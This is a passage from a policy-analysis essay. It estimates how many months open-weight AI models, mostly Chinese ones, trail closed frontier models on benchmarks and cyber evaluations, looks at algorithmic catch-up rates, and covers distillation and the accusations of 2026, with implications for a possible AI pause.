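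Reasoning training also took little compute at first, because nobody had yet scaled it up. By Epoch's estimates, DeepSeek used about 6% more compute for R1 than for V3 and gained 6.7 ECI points. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, a very large model released in February 2025 without reasoning training, took about 100 times as much compute as R1 but scored two points lower.

DeepSeek could therefore repeat the first step without matching OpenAI's budget. It needed a good base model, which it had in V3, and to know that the method worked, which OpenAI had shown by releasing o1-preview. Distillation, or training on another model's outputs, may also have helped.

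The training did not need many human-written examples. DeepSeek also made a version, R1-Zero, that learned to reason without first being shown worked solutions. A commenter on *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls*, a discussion of the essay, quotes the team behind the ARC-AGI benchmark as calling R1-Zero "significantly more important than R1", and asks whether Amodei deliberately underplayed it. A follower that can do without expert examples has one less thing to collect before it can catch up.

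Amodei expected this closeness to be temporary. He argued that several companies could make good reasoning models in early 2025 because all of them were at an early stage of this training, when a little spending brought large gains. Once the leaders were spending far more on it, followers would have to spend more too.

SemiAnalysis has a similar explanation for the whole period since 2022. A leading laboratory makes an advance, and the others then work out what it did and close the gap. On this view, the lag is longest just after a new method appears and shortest once followers have copied it, before the leaders have pushed it much further. The lag was at one of these short points in January 2025, at least for problems with short, checkable answers.

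### CAISI's tests of 2025

R1 was much further behind on work that takes many steps. On 30 September 2025, CAISI published results from testing three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1, an update from August 2025) against four American ones. It used 19 benchmarks, 13 of which measured performance. Some were public and others were private tests it had built with universities and other government agencies. In November it ran many of the same tests on Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model that Moonshot had released that month. The table gives some of the published scores, as percentages of tasks solved.

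| Test | R1 (Jan) | R1-0528 (May) | V3.1 (Aug) | Kimi K2 Thinking (Nov) | Claude Opus 4 (May) | GPT-5 (Aug) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking) | 16.7 | 35.5 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 46.9 | 73.5 |
| CVE-Bench (hacking) | 26.7 | 36.0 | 36.7 | 50.5 | 66.7 | 65.6 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 25.4 | 44.6 | 54.8 | 56.2 | 66.7 | 63.0 |
| GPQA (science) | 72.6 | 81.3 | 79.3 | 83.8 | 78.8 | 86.9 |
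| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 75.0 | 87.6 | 86.2 | 93.1 | 82.2 | 91.8 |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 87.5 | 89.0 | 89.0 | 89.3 | 90.2 | 89.8 |

All six models scored within three points of each other on general knowledge. On the hacking and software tests, R1 solved between 17% and 27% of the problems, and the best American model solved about two and a half to four and a half times as many. This is probably why SemiAnalysis wrote in August 2026 that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work. DeepSeek more than doubled R1's scores on Cybench and SWE-bench Verified in seven months.

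CAISI's 2025 scores put some limits on the lag, though its results do not give one in months. Kimi K2 Thinking came out 168 days after Claude Opus 4 and still scored below it on all three hacking and software tests, so on those it was more than five and a half months behind. On the mathematics test it beat GPT-5, which had come out three months before it.

The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, said that CAISI's September results showed DeepSeek "trailing far behind". That description fits hacking and software, where CAISI reports that the best American model solved over 20% more tasks than the best DeepSeek model. It overstates the gap in science and mathematics, where V3.1 trailed GPT-5 by six to eight points on the tests in the table and beat Claude Opus 4. OpenAI's open-weight model, gpt-oss, also beat V3.1 on both hacking tests, so DeepSeek was not clearly the best open-weight developer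 in that area.

CAISI also found that one of the American models cost 35% less on average than V3.1 for similar performance across the 13 tests. So DeepSeek's low training costs had made it easier for the company to keep up, but had not made its models the cheapest for users. Downloads of its models from model-sharing sites had still risen by nearly 1,000% since January.

### Three months on average

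The three-month average lag in Epoch's October 2025 study covers the period since January 2023. The more precise estimate was 3.5 months, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.3 months. The interval for the 7-point gap in score was 0 to 14 points.

The lag varied a lot around its three-month average. Epoch dates the first open-weight match for GPT-4 to DeepSeek-V2 in May 2024, about 14 months after GPT-4's release, because the two models' scores (125 and 126) were too close to tell apart. A few months later, Llama 3.1 405B had closed the gap completely, but OpenAI reopened it in September by releasing its first reasoning models. The average therefore describes the period reasonably well, but it would have been a bad forecast at most points within it.

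In Epoch's October 2025 data, the best open-weight model was R1-0528, about 10 points behind GPT-5. Epoch warned that the real gap was probably smaller, because the newest open-weight models did not yet have enough test results for a score. Later results confirmed this. Epoch's May 2026 data, which include the July 2025 version of Qwen3, show a gap of only about 4 points at GPT-5's release.

The same thing could happen to any recent estimate, because a frontier model from OpenAI or Google tends to get tested sooner than an open-weight model from a smaller company.

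### After R1

The lag seems to have grown again during 2025. *How far behind are open models* (2026) applies the threshold method to 17 benchmarks, eight private and nine public, and gets about 110 measurements of the lag. On both private and public benchmarks, the lag was smallest around the release of R1 and has grown since. The two sets share no benchmarks, so their agreement is decent evidence that the trend is real. Limiting the analysis to Chinese open-weight models barely changes the result, at least back to July 2024.

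The data have weaknesses. Some scores from 2023 and 2024 come from the developers themselves, which makes the early part of the trend less reliable. The researchers also used an AI model, Claude Opus 4.7, to select which thresholds to count. They overruled it in some cases, always to include a measurement it had rejected.

The study's researchers also run WeirdML, a private benchmark of unusual machine-learning tasks. An earlier post about it, *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* (2025), found that R1 never caught up with OpenAI's first reasoning models on these tasks. R1-0528 was better but still fell short of o1. Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai then roughly caught up with DeepSeek but got no further. Eleven months after o1-preview, no open-weight model had matched it on WeirdML. The post describes its conclusions as tentative. WeirdML is also one of the study's 17 benchmarks,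 so the two findings are not fully independent.

The ECI gives a similar picture for the question that matters most to a pause, which is how long each new closed model stayed ahead:

- OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, and DeepSeek passed it with R1 after 130 days (4.3 months).
- OpenAI released o1 in December 2024, and Alibaba passed it with the July version of Qwen3 after 220 days (7.2 months).
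- OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and Moonshot passed it with Kimi K2.5 in January 2026, after 286 days (9.4 months).

The last two intervals shrink to 5.3 and 7.5 months if R1-0528 counts as level with o1 and V3.2 as level with o3, which is reasonable given how close the scores were. Even then, each interval is longer than the one before. There are only three intervals, and all start from an OpenAI release, but they fit Amodei's expectation that reasoning would be harder to copy once the leaders had moved past the first step.

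yaroslavvb's data show the opposite trend. On the Artificial Analysis index, the lag peaked at 9.8 months with V3 and then fell to between 2 and 3.5 months by June 2026. Some of this is compatible with a gap that widened during 2025, because the lag could have grown after R1 and then shrunk again in the first half of 2026. The starting point is also shaky, because the index is less reliable for older models such as Claude 3 Opus and V3. If V3 had matched GPT-4o instead, as it did in SemiAnalysis's tests, the peak would have been about two months lower.

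## Estimates of the lag in 2026 and why they disagree

Estimates of the lag made in 2026 range from a little over one month to about ten months. Sometimes one analyst gets very different answers for the same model. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier* (scaling01, 2026) put Moonshot's Kimi K3, announced on 16 July, less than two months behind the American frontier on one index and about five months behind on another. In September, a Mozilla report put Chinese open-weight models about four months behind, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

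The table lists the main estimates, first for general capability and then for cyber skills. CAISI named the closed models that GLM-5.2 matched but gave no number of months, so the two CAISI figures are the time between the release dates of those models and GLM-5.2. Raschka's figure is measured to 3 December.

| Source | Date (2026) | Follower | Capability and test | Level with | Lag (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
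| scaling01 | July | Kimi K3 | General, Artificial Analysis index | Between Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 | 1.2–1.6 |
| yaroslavvb | June | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General, Artificial Analysis index | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.2 |
| Raschka | December | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General, Artificial Analysis Progress Index | Claude Fable 5.1 | 3.1 |
| yaroslavvb | June | GLM-5.2 | General, Artificial Analysis index | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 |
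| Mozilla, in Tom's Hardware | September | Chinese open-weight models | General | Not given | About 4 |
| Epoch AI | May | Best open-weight model, January to May | General, ECI | Average over the period | 4 (6 on the stricter rule) |
| scaling01 | July | Kimi K3 | General, estimated ECI | Between GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro | 4.4–5.3 |
| 17-benchmark study | 2026 | Best open-weight models | General, nine public benchmarks | Many pairs | 4–6 |
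| SemiAnalysis | August | Kimi K2.6 | Agent tasks, four benchmarks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.8 |
| SemiAnalysis | August | GLM-5.2 | Agent tasks, four benchmarks | GPT-5.2 | 6 |
| CAISI | July | GLM-5.2 | General, four domains | GPT-5.2 | 6 |
| Epoch AI | September | Open-weight models | Reasoning about furniture assembly | Not given | About 7 |
| CAISI | May | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General, five domains | GPT-5 | About 8 |
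| 17-benchmark study | 2026 | Best open-weight models | General, eight private benchmarks | Many pairs | 8–10 |
| AISI | July | GLM-5.2 | Cyber, 70 short tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 |
| CAISI | July | GLM-5.2 | Cyber, several benchmarks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 |
| AISI | July | GLM-5.2 | Cyber, simulated networks | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 |
| Barry | October | GLM-5.3 | Cyber, Epoch's cyber index | Not given | 6–7 |

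The estimates differ partly because they cover different followers, but more because analysts chose to test different things. Even for the same follower, general estimates of the lag disagree, at 3.4 and 6 months for GLM-5.2 and 2.2 and 8 months for V4 Pro.

Nearly all of these estimates are for open-weight models, but a closed follower can also overtake a leader that has paused. Epoch AI's May scores give a rough estimate of the lag for one closed follower, Meta, which released Muse Spark on 8 April with an ECI of 155.1. Anthropic and OpenAI had both passed that score 62 days earlier, so Meta was about two months behind. Kimi K2.6, the best open-weight model that month, was five months behind on the same point scores.

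### One model on two indices

The estimate of 1.2 to 1.6 months comes from the Artificial Analysis index, where Kimi K3 ranked third behind Fable 5, then 37 days old, and GPT-5.6 Sol, then a week old. Epoch had not yet given K3 an ECI score, so scaling01 calculated a preliminary one of 155.5 (90% interval 153.9 to 158.2) from results that Epoch and Moonshot had published. That score put K3 among closed models from February and March.

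The two indices weight skills differently. By scaling01's count, agent tasks and short programming problems make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index. The ECI gives more weight to hard problems in other fields, where K3 was weaker. On FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, K3 scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old. scaling01 concludes that the Artificial Analysis index measures everyday usefulness and the ECI measures general ability. That seems right, and the ECI is probably the better guide for a pause meant to hold back new abilities.

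The newsletter Interconnects, whose author works on open models at the research institute Ai2, also criticizes averages, because two models can have nearly the same average while one is far behind on a single test. The author thinks it more likely that the Artificial Analysis index is somewhat unrepresentative of the frontier than that open models are closer than ever. But he expects open models to stay close in programming, where there is plenty of public code to learn from and a computer can check the answers.

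Dborin's data on individual benchmarks fit this. The lag on Artificial Analysis's coding index fell from 15 months to one or two, while most of the other lags grew moderately. An index that includes a lot of programming will therefore show followers catching up faster than they are in most other subjects.

Moonshot's own choice of tests for K3 is narrower still. It published 35 benchmark results, and K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. But 24 of the 35 tested vision or agent work, and none tested hacking, biology or long documents. @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* (2026) covers a September analysis by the research firm RedMonk, in which K3 ranked third on SWE-bench Verified but only tenth on the Vals Index, a more practical test of agents. Claude Opus 5 ranked first on the Vals Index.

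Even people using the same company's data disagree. In a talk summarised in Conffab's *State of the AI Model Landscape*, a speaker from Artificial Analysis said that open-weight models had trailed by roughly three to nine months since mid-2023. He compared Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro to Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2, which were four to five months older. Using Artificial Analysis's index, yaroslavvb matched V4 Pro to Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was only 2.2 months older.

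Revisions to the index may account for some of that difference. Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) gave V4 Pro a score of 52 at the end of April. In yaroslavvb's June data, GLM-5.2 set a new open-weight record with a score of 51, so V4 Pro's score there must have been below 51.

### The dispute over DeepSeek V4 Pro

DeepSeek's results implied a lag of two months, while CAISI's implied eight. CAISI's scores for V4 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, one of the two models DeepSeek claimed to have matched, show why the estimates differ.

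| Benchmark | Subject | V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Mathematics | 97% | 92% | +5 |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 96% | 94% | +2 |
| FrontierScience | Science | 74% | 72% | +2 |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | 96% | 95% | +1 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Science | 90% | 91% | −1 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Software | 74% | 79% | −5 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking | 32% | 46% | −14 |
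| PortBench (private) | Software | 44% | 60% | −16 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | Abstract reasoning | 46% | 63% | −17 |

DeepSeek's claim holds for mathematics and science, even on CAISI's figures, but it fails on abstract reasoning, hacking and the private software test. Most of the dispute is therefore about how much each subject should count.

CAISI, a US government body, says it fixed its benchmark suite before seeing any results. This is a good though limited answer to the natural suspicion that it picked tests that make a Chinese model look weak. One of its charts shows only benchmarks on which V4 Pro trails, but the eight-month estimate comes from the whole suite.

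A list fixed in advance may still not be the right one. Someone who thinks abstract puzzles deserve less than a fifth of the weight could just as honestly commit to a different suite and get a shorter lag.

In CAISI's July tests, GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro scored within about two points of each other on seven of the benchmarks outside hacking, and V4 Pro was slightly ahead on PortBench. GLM-5.2 did better on hacking (39% against 32%). Yet CAISI put GLM-5.2 level with GPT-5.2, which is four months newer than GPT-5, the model it matched to V4 Pro. The July scores did not include ARC-AGI-2, which may explain part of that gain.

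CAISI's test settings are also open to objection. CAISI says its SWE-bench Verified scores tend to be lower than other testers', probably because of differences in prompts, software and token budgets. Its ARC-AGI-2 scores for Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 are about six points below the official ones, partly because it averages the results differently. These choices lower the closed models' scores too, so they would lengthen the estimated lag only if they lowered V4 Pro's scores more. The hacking score is weaker evidence, because CAISI ran V4 Pro on only some of the tasks and estimated the rest.

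Eight months is a defensible estimate of V4 Pro's lag, but at the high end. The model is five months behind on AISI's short cyber tasks. DeepSeek's estimate of two months is much harder to defend, except on mathematics, science and similar self-contained questions.

### Public and private benchmarks

Z.ai made a similar claim for GLM-5.2, and outside testing again suggested a longer lag. The company placed the model's programming ability between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, which would mean a lag of two months at most. CAISI agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight programming model, but it scored only 42% on the private PortBench test. Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released more than four months before GLM-5.2, had scored 60% in CAISI's spring tests.

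The 17-benchmark study found the same difference on a larger scale, with open models four to six months behind on public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on private ones. The researchers, like Epoch, suspect that open developers train more towards public tests.

This is probably the main reason for the difference, but the lag measured on private benchmarks could be too long. OpenAI had access to some of the FrontierMath problems, and companies that ran their closed models on ARC-AGI may have seen some of its tasks. If either helped the closed models, they reached score thresholds earlier than they otherwise would have, which lengthened the measured lag. The private and public benchmarks also cover different subjects. All three of the study's reasoning benchmarks are private, so the data can't show whether open models are weak at reasoning or weak on tests they have not seen.

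Epoch AI tested models on a more unusual task, answering questions about 60 photographs of half-built IKEA furniture from three builds. The best score rose from 28% to 80% in ten months, and open-weight models trailed by about seven months. Few developers are likely to have trained models specifically for furniture assembly, so the seven-month lag fits the view that followers are further behind on unfamiliar tasks, though the sample is small.

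The lag on real work may be longer than on any of these tests. Developers tend to train on tasks that a computer can mark, because those are the easiest to learn from, and benchmark makers favor such tasks too. Closed developers also have more paying business customers, whose use of the models shows what goes wrong. The 17-benchmark researchers offer this as speculation, but it is consistent with SemiAnalysis's report that its staff still prefer Fable 5 to Kimi K3 for daily work, even though Kimi K3 may score higher on SemiAnalysis's four agent benchmarks. The staff attribute this partly to Anthropic's better software around the model.

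RedMonk tried to estimate when open models became good enough for practical use. Using the Claude and ChatGPT models of November 2025 as one yardstick, it judged that open models reached that level in April 2026, or July at the latest, a lag of five to eight months. This estimate is based on judgement rather than a score, but it falls in the same range as those from CAISI and the private benchmarks.

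### Tests of cyber skills

AISI based its estimate of four to seven months on two kinds of test. One is a set of 70 short tasks that each test a specific skill, graded by the experience a person would typically need. Eighteen suit someone with a technical background and little security experience, 25 an apprentice, 19 a practitioner, and eight an expert with ten or more years in the field. Each model got five attempts at every task. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 at all four levels. Clark puts the gap at 4.3 months in *Import AI 465*.

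The simulated networks test whether a model can carry out a whole operation without help. The main one has 32 steps and about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that it would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. AISI ran each model ten times. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.5, but DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was released nearly seven months earlier and was not at the cyber frontier. V4 Pro therefore lagged the frontier by at least about seven months on this test.

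AISI gave every model the same number of tokens, but token prices differ. At the developers' list prices, a full run on the network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. One Opus run costs as much as about 70 V4 Pro runs. Running V4 Pro that many times would shorten the effective lag on tasks it sometimes solves, but not on those it never solves.

UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3 in July, a week after Moonshot announced it. On the test of exploit development, K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 24%. The best closed models reached the most serious outcome on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks, and K3 reached it on none. On the 32-step network, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. K3 finished the network in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models finished it in six and seven.

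The two institutes did not convert these scores into months, but CAISI's earlier results give a lower limit for the lag. Claude Mythos Preview scored 57% on the same exploit test, and Anthropic announced it on 7 April, 100 days before K3. K3 was therefore at least 3.3 months behind the frontier on this test. The comparison is approximate, since GLM-5.2 scored 21% on the test in CAISI's evaluation and 24% in the joint one two weeks later.

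The security company Irregular ran K3 on its own machines and got more favourable results. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that K3 was the first open-weight model to solve any challenge in the company's set of multi-stage scenarios. Every publicly evaluated model had scored zero on that set at the end of 2025, and closed models began solving some of it in early 2026. By that measure K3 was about half a year behind them, or a little less. It solved nothing in Irregular's hardest set, which uses real software.

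Barry's October figure of six to seven months for GLM-5.3 comes from Epoch AI's cyber index. The index combines about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test whether a model can construct exploits, so it measures a narrower range of skills than AISI's tests. It covers only cyber skills, although a November article in Tom's Hardware describes the figure as the gap in intelligence between GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5. The figure is also backward-looking, so it does not predict how long GLM's successors will take to match Opus 5.5.

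A model six or seven months behind can still be dangerous. Two weeks later, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had produced working exploits for six releases of Firefox, at about $1,000 each.

### Why long tasks show a larger lag

Two models that look almost equal on a single step can perform very differently on a long task, because small differences in reliability add up. If the steps are independent, a model that gets each step right 95% of the time will finish about 19% of its attempts at a 32-step task, while one that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish about 72%.

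This explains why the difference in scores is larger on long tasks, but not why the lag in months is also larger. If GLM-5.2 were as reliable as Opus 4.6 at every step, it would finish long tasks as often as Opus 4.6, and the lag would be four months on both kinds of test. The lag can be longer on long tasks only if the follower is worse at something the short tasks don't measure.

Irregular thinks this is reliability over long sessions. It believes open-weight models trail more in recovering from setbacks and turning partial progress into a finished result than in basic security knowledge. GLM-5.2 often completed the early stages of Irregular's multi-stage scenarios but solved none of them. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, suspects that open models generalise less well than their scores suggest, and that Moonshot may have tuned K3 around benchmarks. Anthropic competes with these developers,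 though SemiAnalysis has said similar things about public benchmarks. Distillation may contribute too, if the closed models that followers learn from refuse to help with hacking.

There is some evidence of this outside cyber too. METR, a non-profit that measures the length of tasks AI models can complete, estimated that Moonshot's Kimi K2 of November 2025 had a 50% chance of completing a task of about an hour. That was level with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was more than eight months older.

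The evidence from AISI's networks is weaker than it looks. AISI cannot tell whether a model stalled because one step was too hard or because it lost track of the plan. Anthropic released Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 73 days apart, so one step in its release schedule accounts for the whole difference between AISI's estimates of four and seven months. I trust the direction of the difference more than its size.

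### Whether the lag is growing

The estimated lag depends on the measure. The lag on the ECI has been roughly flat, with Epoch AI's average rising from three months to four, well within the margin of error. Point scores put Kimi K2.6 five months behind in April and K3 between 4.4 and 5.3 months behind in July.

The Artificial Analysis lag has varied without a clear trend. It was 2.2 months for V4 Pro in April, 3.4 for GLM-5.2 in June and under two for K3 in July. On the company's related Progress Index, it was between two and three months in November. But the score gap on the Intelligence Index widened from 6 points at the end of April to 18 in late November, partly because the company changed the index and partly because the closed models improved quickly.

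SemiAnalysis sees the lag shrinking quickly. It divides the history of language models into three eras and finds that open models caught up with the first closed model of each era in half the time they had needed in the era before. They took 8.5 months in the reasoning era and 4.8 months in the current agent era. But the 4.8-month figure depends on starting the agent era with Claude Opus 4.5. GPT-5.2 scored higher on the same benchmarks, and open models took six months to pass it. If the agent era starts with GPT-5.2 instead, the catch-up time still falls, but not by half.

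The 17-benchmark study found instead that the lag had grown since R1. It is the best evidence that the lag is growing, because it covers many tests, but it ended too early to include K3.

AISI found that the lag in cyber skills fell from 6–10 months in 2025 to 4–7 months in mid-2026. The closed models in that comparison came out in February or earlier, so it leaves out Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which in April made some of the largest jumps AISI has ever recorded. AISI warns that its result does not predict whether open models will repeat those jumps. Epoch's October estimate of 6–7 months is at the top of AISI's range. That could be an early sign that the April jumps widened the lag again, or just a difference between the two sets of tests.

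Tom's Hardware reported in November that the general lag could grow to nine months, because American authorities had restricted Chinese companies' access to rented chips and closed developers had made distillation harder. This is a forecast, and the next few Chinese releases will test it.

scaling01 also tried to forecast the forward-looking lag, the one that matters for a pause. Extending the trend line for Chinese models on the ECI, the author expected them to reach the level of Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic announced it. The 90% interval was roughly 9 to 14 months. Using Moonshot's own faster trend gave 8.6 months. All of these are much longer than the same author's backward-looking estimate of about five months, mainly because Mythos Preview was so far above the previous frontier.

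The wait is shorter in the Artificial Analysis data. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, and scaling01 puts its ECI at 160, about a point below Mythos Preview. On Raschka's index, K3.1 Pro had passed Fable 5 by 4 November, when Moonshot published its weights, so the wait for Fable 5 was 4.9 months at most. If the ECI forecast is right, the wait for Mythos Preview, which has about the same ability, will be around twice as long.

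## How followers catch up and which routes stay open during a pause

Forecasts like these extend trends from a period when the leading laboratories kept releasing new models. Followers' progress during a pause would depend on how they had been catching up. They can wait for training to get cheaper, train on answers from a leader's model, copy the leader's methods, hire its staff, buy more chips or steal the model itself. Only some of these routes depend on the leader continuing to advance.

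### Falling training costs

The compute needed to train a model to a given level falls every year because developers find better algorithms and training data, and chips also get cheaper. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the gain at about 1.3× a year from chips and about 3× from algorithms, so the cost of repeating a given result falls roughly fourfold a year.

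Repeating a result also costs less than reaching it first. Laboratories spend most of their compute on experiments rather than final training runs, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), and some experiments fail. A follower can skip some of these failures because it knows roughly which approach worked. It can also commit to a large training run with less risk, because the leader has already shown that the result is possible. And it can use the leader's model to write training examples, which nobody could do before that model existed.

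Estimates of the yearly saving in compute differ by a factor of 20. The usual starting point is *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which covers models from 2012 to 2023 and finds that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance falls about 3× a year. It counts only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, so it misses the reasoning training that drove much of the progress after 2024.

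Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate about 6× a year. They assume that a model's capability C depends on its training compute F like this:

C = k log F + b

Here k is how much capability a model gains from extra compute, and b is the quality of its algorithms and data. The average k within three families of Llama models, each trained by Meta at several sizes with one recipe, was 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year. A developer can therefore reach the same C a year later with about 6 times less compute (exp(0.297 / 0.168)). This result depends heavily on k, and is 4× using the Llama 2 family alone and 20× using the Llama 3.1 family alone.

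MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a range of 16× to 60× for the yearly reduction in the compute needed to reach a given level of AI capability. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a non-profit that works on the dangers of advanced AI. For each of a series of scores on the Artificial Analysis index, its researcher found the models that had reached the score with less compute than any earlier model, and fitted a line through them. The median saving was 16× a year and a weighted average was 57×. After considering other evidence, he estimates 20×, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×.

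Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews this literature and gives a best guess of about 10×, with a range from 2× to 50× and the caveat that the best guess might change from day to day. The guess is not independent of the 6× figure, because three of the five researchers behind that figure work at Epoch.

| Source | Saving per year | What it counts | Months to make up a tenfold compute shortage |
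|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 3× | Pre-training only, to 2023 | 25 |
| Ho and colleagues | 6× (1× to 50×) | Most capable models, without distilled ones | 15 |
| Ho and colleagues | 9× (3× to 40×) | Models with the best algorithms | 13 |
| Epoch AI | 10× (2× to 50×) | All training, best guess | 12 |
| MIRI, median | 16× | Catch-up, with distilled models | 10 |
| MIRI, overall view | 20× (2× to 200×) | Catch-up, with other evidence | 9 |
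| MIRI, weighted average | 57× | Catch-up, with distilled models | 7 |

The last column assumes that a leader stops today and that a follower has a tenth of the leader's compute and no other help. If the compute needed to match a given model falls by a factor of r each year, the follower needs 12 × ln 10 / ln r months to match the leader's model.

### Why the estimates differ

Much of the spread in the estimates comes from measuring different things. MIRI measures catch-up, or how fast the cost of reaching a capability level falls after a developer first reaches it. Ho and colleagues mainly measure how fast better software advances the frontier. Catch-up can be faster because followers have an example to copy and a model to learn from. Ho and colleagues also exclude distilled models where they can identify them, while MIRI includes them because developers will normally use existing models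 to train new ones. Including them is better for estimating catch-up during a pause, at least while the leader's models stay on sale.

The catch-up method is also noisy. Models that reached 50 points on the index give a compute saving of about 2× a year, while models that reached 45 give nearly 30,000×. The first model at 45 in the data was Grok 3, which xAI had trained with a great deal of compute. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached the same level with far less compute. As *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* acknowledges, algorithms did not improve that much in a week. xAI had used more compute than it needed to.

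Rohin Shah, a Google DeepMind researcher who worked on the 6× estimate, made this criticism in the comments under MIRI's post, arguing that Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B were driving the result. MIRI's researcher reran the analysis without them and got a weighted average of 44× and the same median of 16×, and Shah withdrew that objection. He still thinks the method overstates catch-up, because developers tune newer models more closely to the tests and because reasoning models do some of their computation when they answer rather than during training. But he agrees that 3× is too low. His own forecast for the year to September 2026 was a saving of about 13×, not far from MIRI's 20×.

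For planning a pause, a catch-up rate of 10× to 20× a year is probably the best guide. At that rate, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute would take 9 to 12 months to catch up, but most measured lags are between two and eight months. Followers must have had other help or trained with more than a tenth of the leader's compute, and both are likely.

This route stays open during a pause because developers everywhere work on efficiency. At 20× a year, six months of progress would cut the compute needed to match the paused model by a factor of about 4.5. The leader would contribute less if its researchers stopped too. Some improvements help only developers with a lot of compute. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* estimates that the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, cuts compute by a factor of 10 to 50 at large scale, while some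 other innovations save almost nothing in training.

Governments can do little to stop ideas from spreading, but they can adjust their compute limits to account for them. An agreement that bans training runs above a fixed amount of compute gets weaker over time, because each year a smaller run can reach the same capability. The verification study concludes that inspectors would have to monitor more and more compute, or monitor a lot from the start.

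### Cheaper access and higher performance

Falling costs help the leader as well as the follower. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, separate the two effects. They write a model's performance as

p = f_a(f_h(i))

where i is the money spent on training, f_h turns money into computation and f_a turns computation into performance. Both functions improve over time.

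The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less, so more developers can afford it. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that a given budget buys a better model. A developer with a large budget therefore gets new capabilities first, and it usually has better models by the time smaller developers can afford those capabilities. Leaders also raise their budgets faster. GPT-3 cost about $4.6 million to train in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million. Followers can therefore keep catching up with older models without overtaking the leader.

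A leader that pauses gives up the performance effect, but the access effect continues for everyone else. Pilz and colleagues describe a similar catch-up on tasks that AI has nearly solved, such as reading handwritten digits. The leader can't improve much beyond 99% accuracy, so smaller developers draw close to it. A pause also limits the leader's progress, but a developer that hasn't joined the pause can overtake the leader after catching up.

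### Distillation from deployed models

To distil a closed model, a developer sends it questions and trains its own model on the good answers. Strictly, distillation means training on all the probabilities that the teacher model assigns to possible answers, which customers of a closed model usually can't see. Most people now use the word for training on the answers alone.

A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that a developer can reuse each answer from a rival's model many times, so one expensive query yields a lot of training material. Reuters' review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and company documents appears in The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. In one case from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them, built 10,750 examples in two languages and used these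 to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further. In another, Alibaba researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese.

Distillation, or training a model on another model's answers, helps followers catch up with a paused leader's deployed model faster. It cannot take them past that model, because the answers contain only what the deployed model can do. A student model can end up better than its teacher, but the extra ability has to come from elsewhere, such as the follower's own reinforcement learning or answers from another company's stronger model. Distillation also doesn't close the unreleased part of a lead, because nobody outside the laboratory can send questions to an unreleased model.

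The limit matters less while a follower is still behind. During a pause the leader's best public model stays the same, and followers can keep collecting its answers as long as it is on sale. The leader could withdraw the model but would lose the income from it, and followers could still use the answers they had saved.

### The accusations of 2026

Anthropic made the first large accusation of the year on 23 February, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). It said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, a Shanghai developer, had generated more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, against its terms of service and its ban on users in certain regions. None of the three had replied publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared. Anthropic later accused Alibaba of extracting 28 million responses,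 according to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*.

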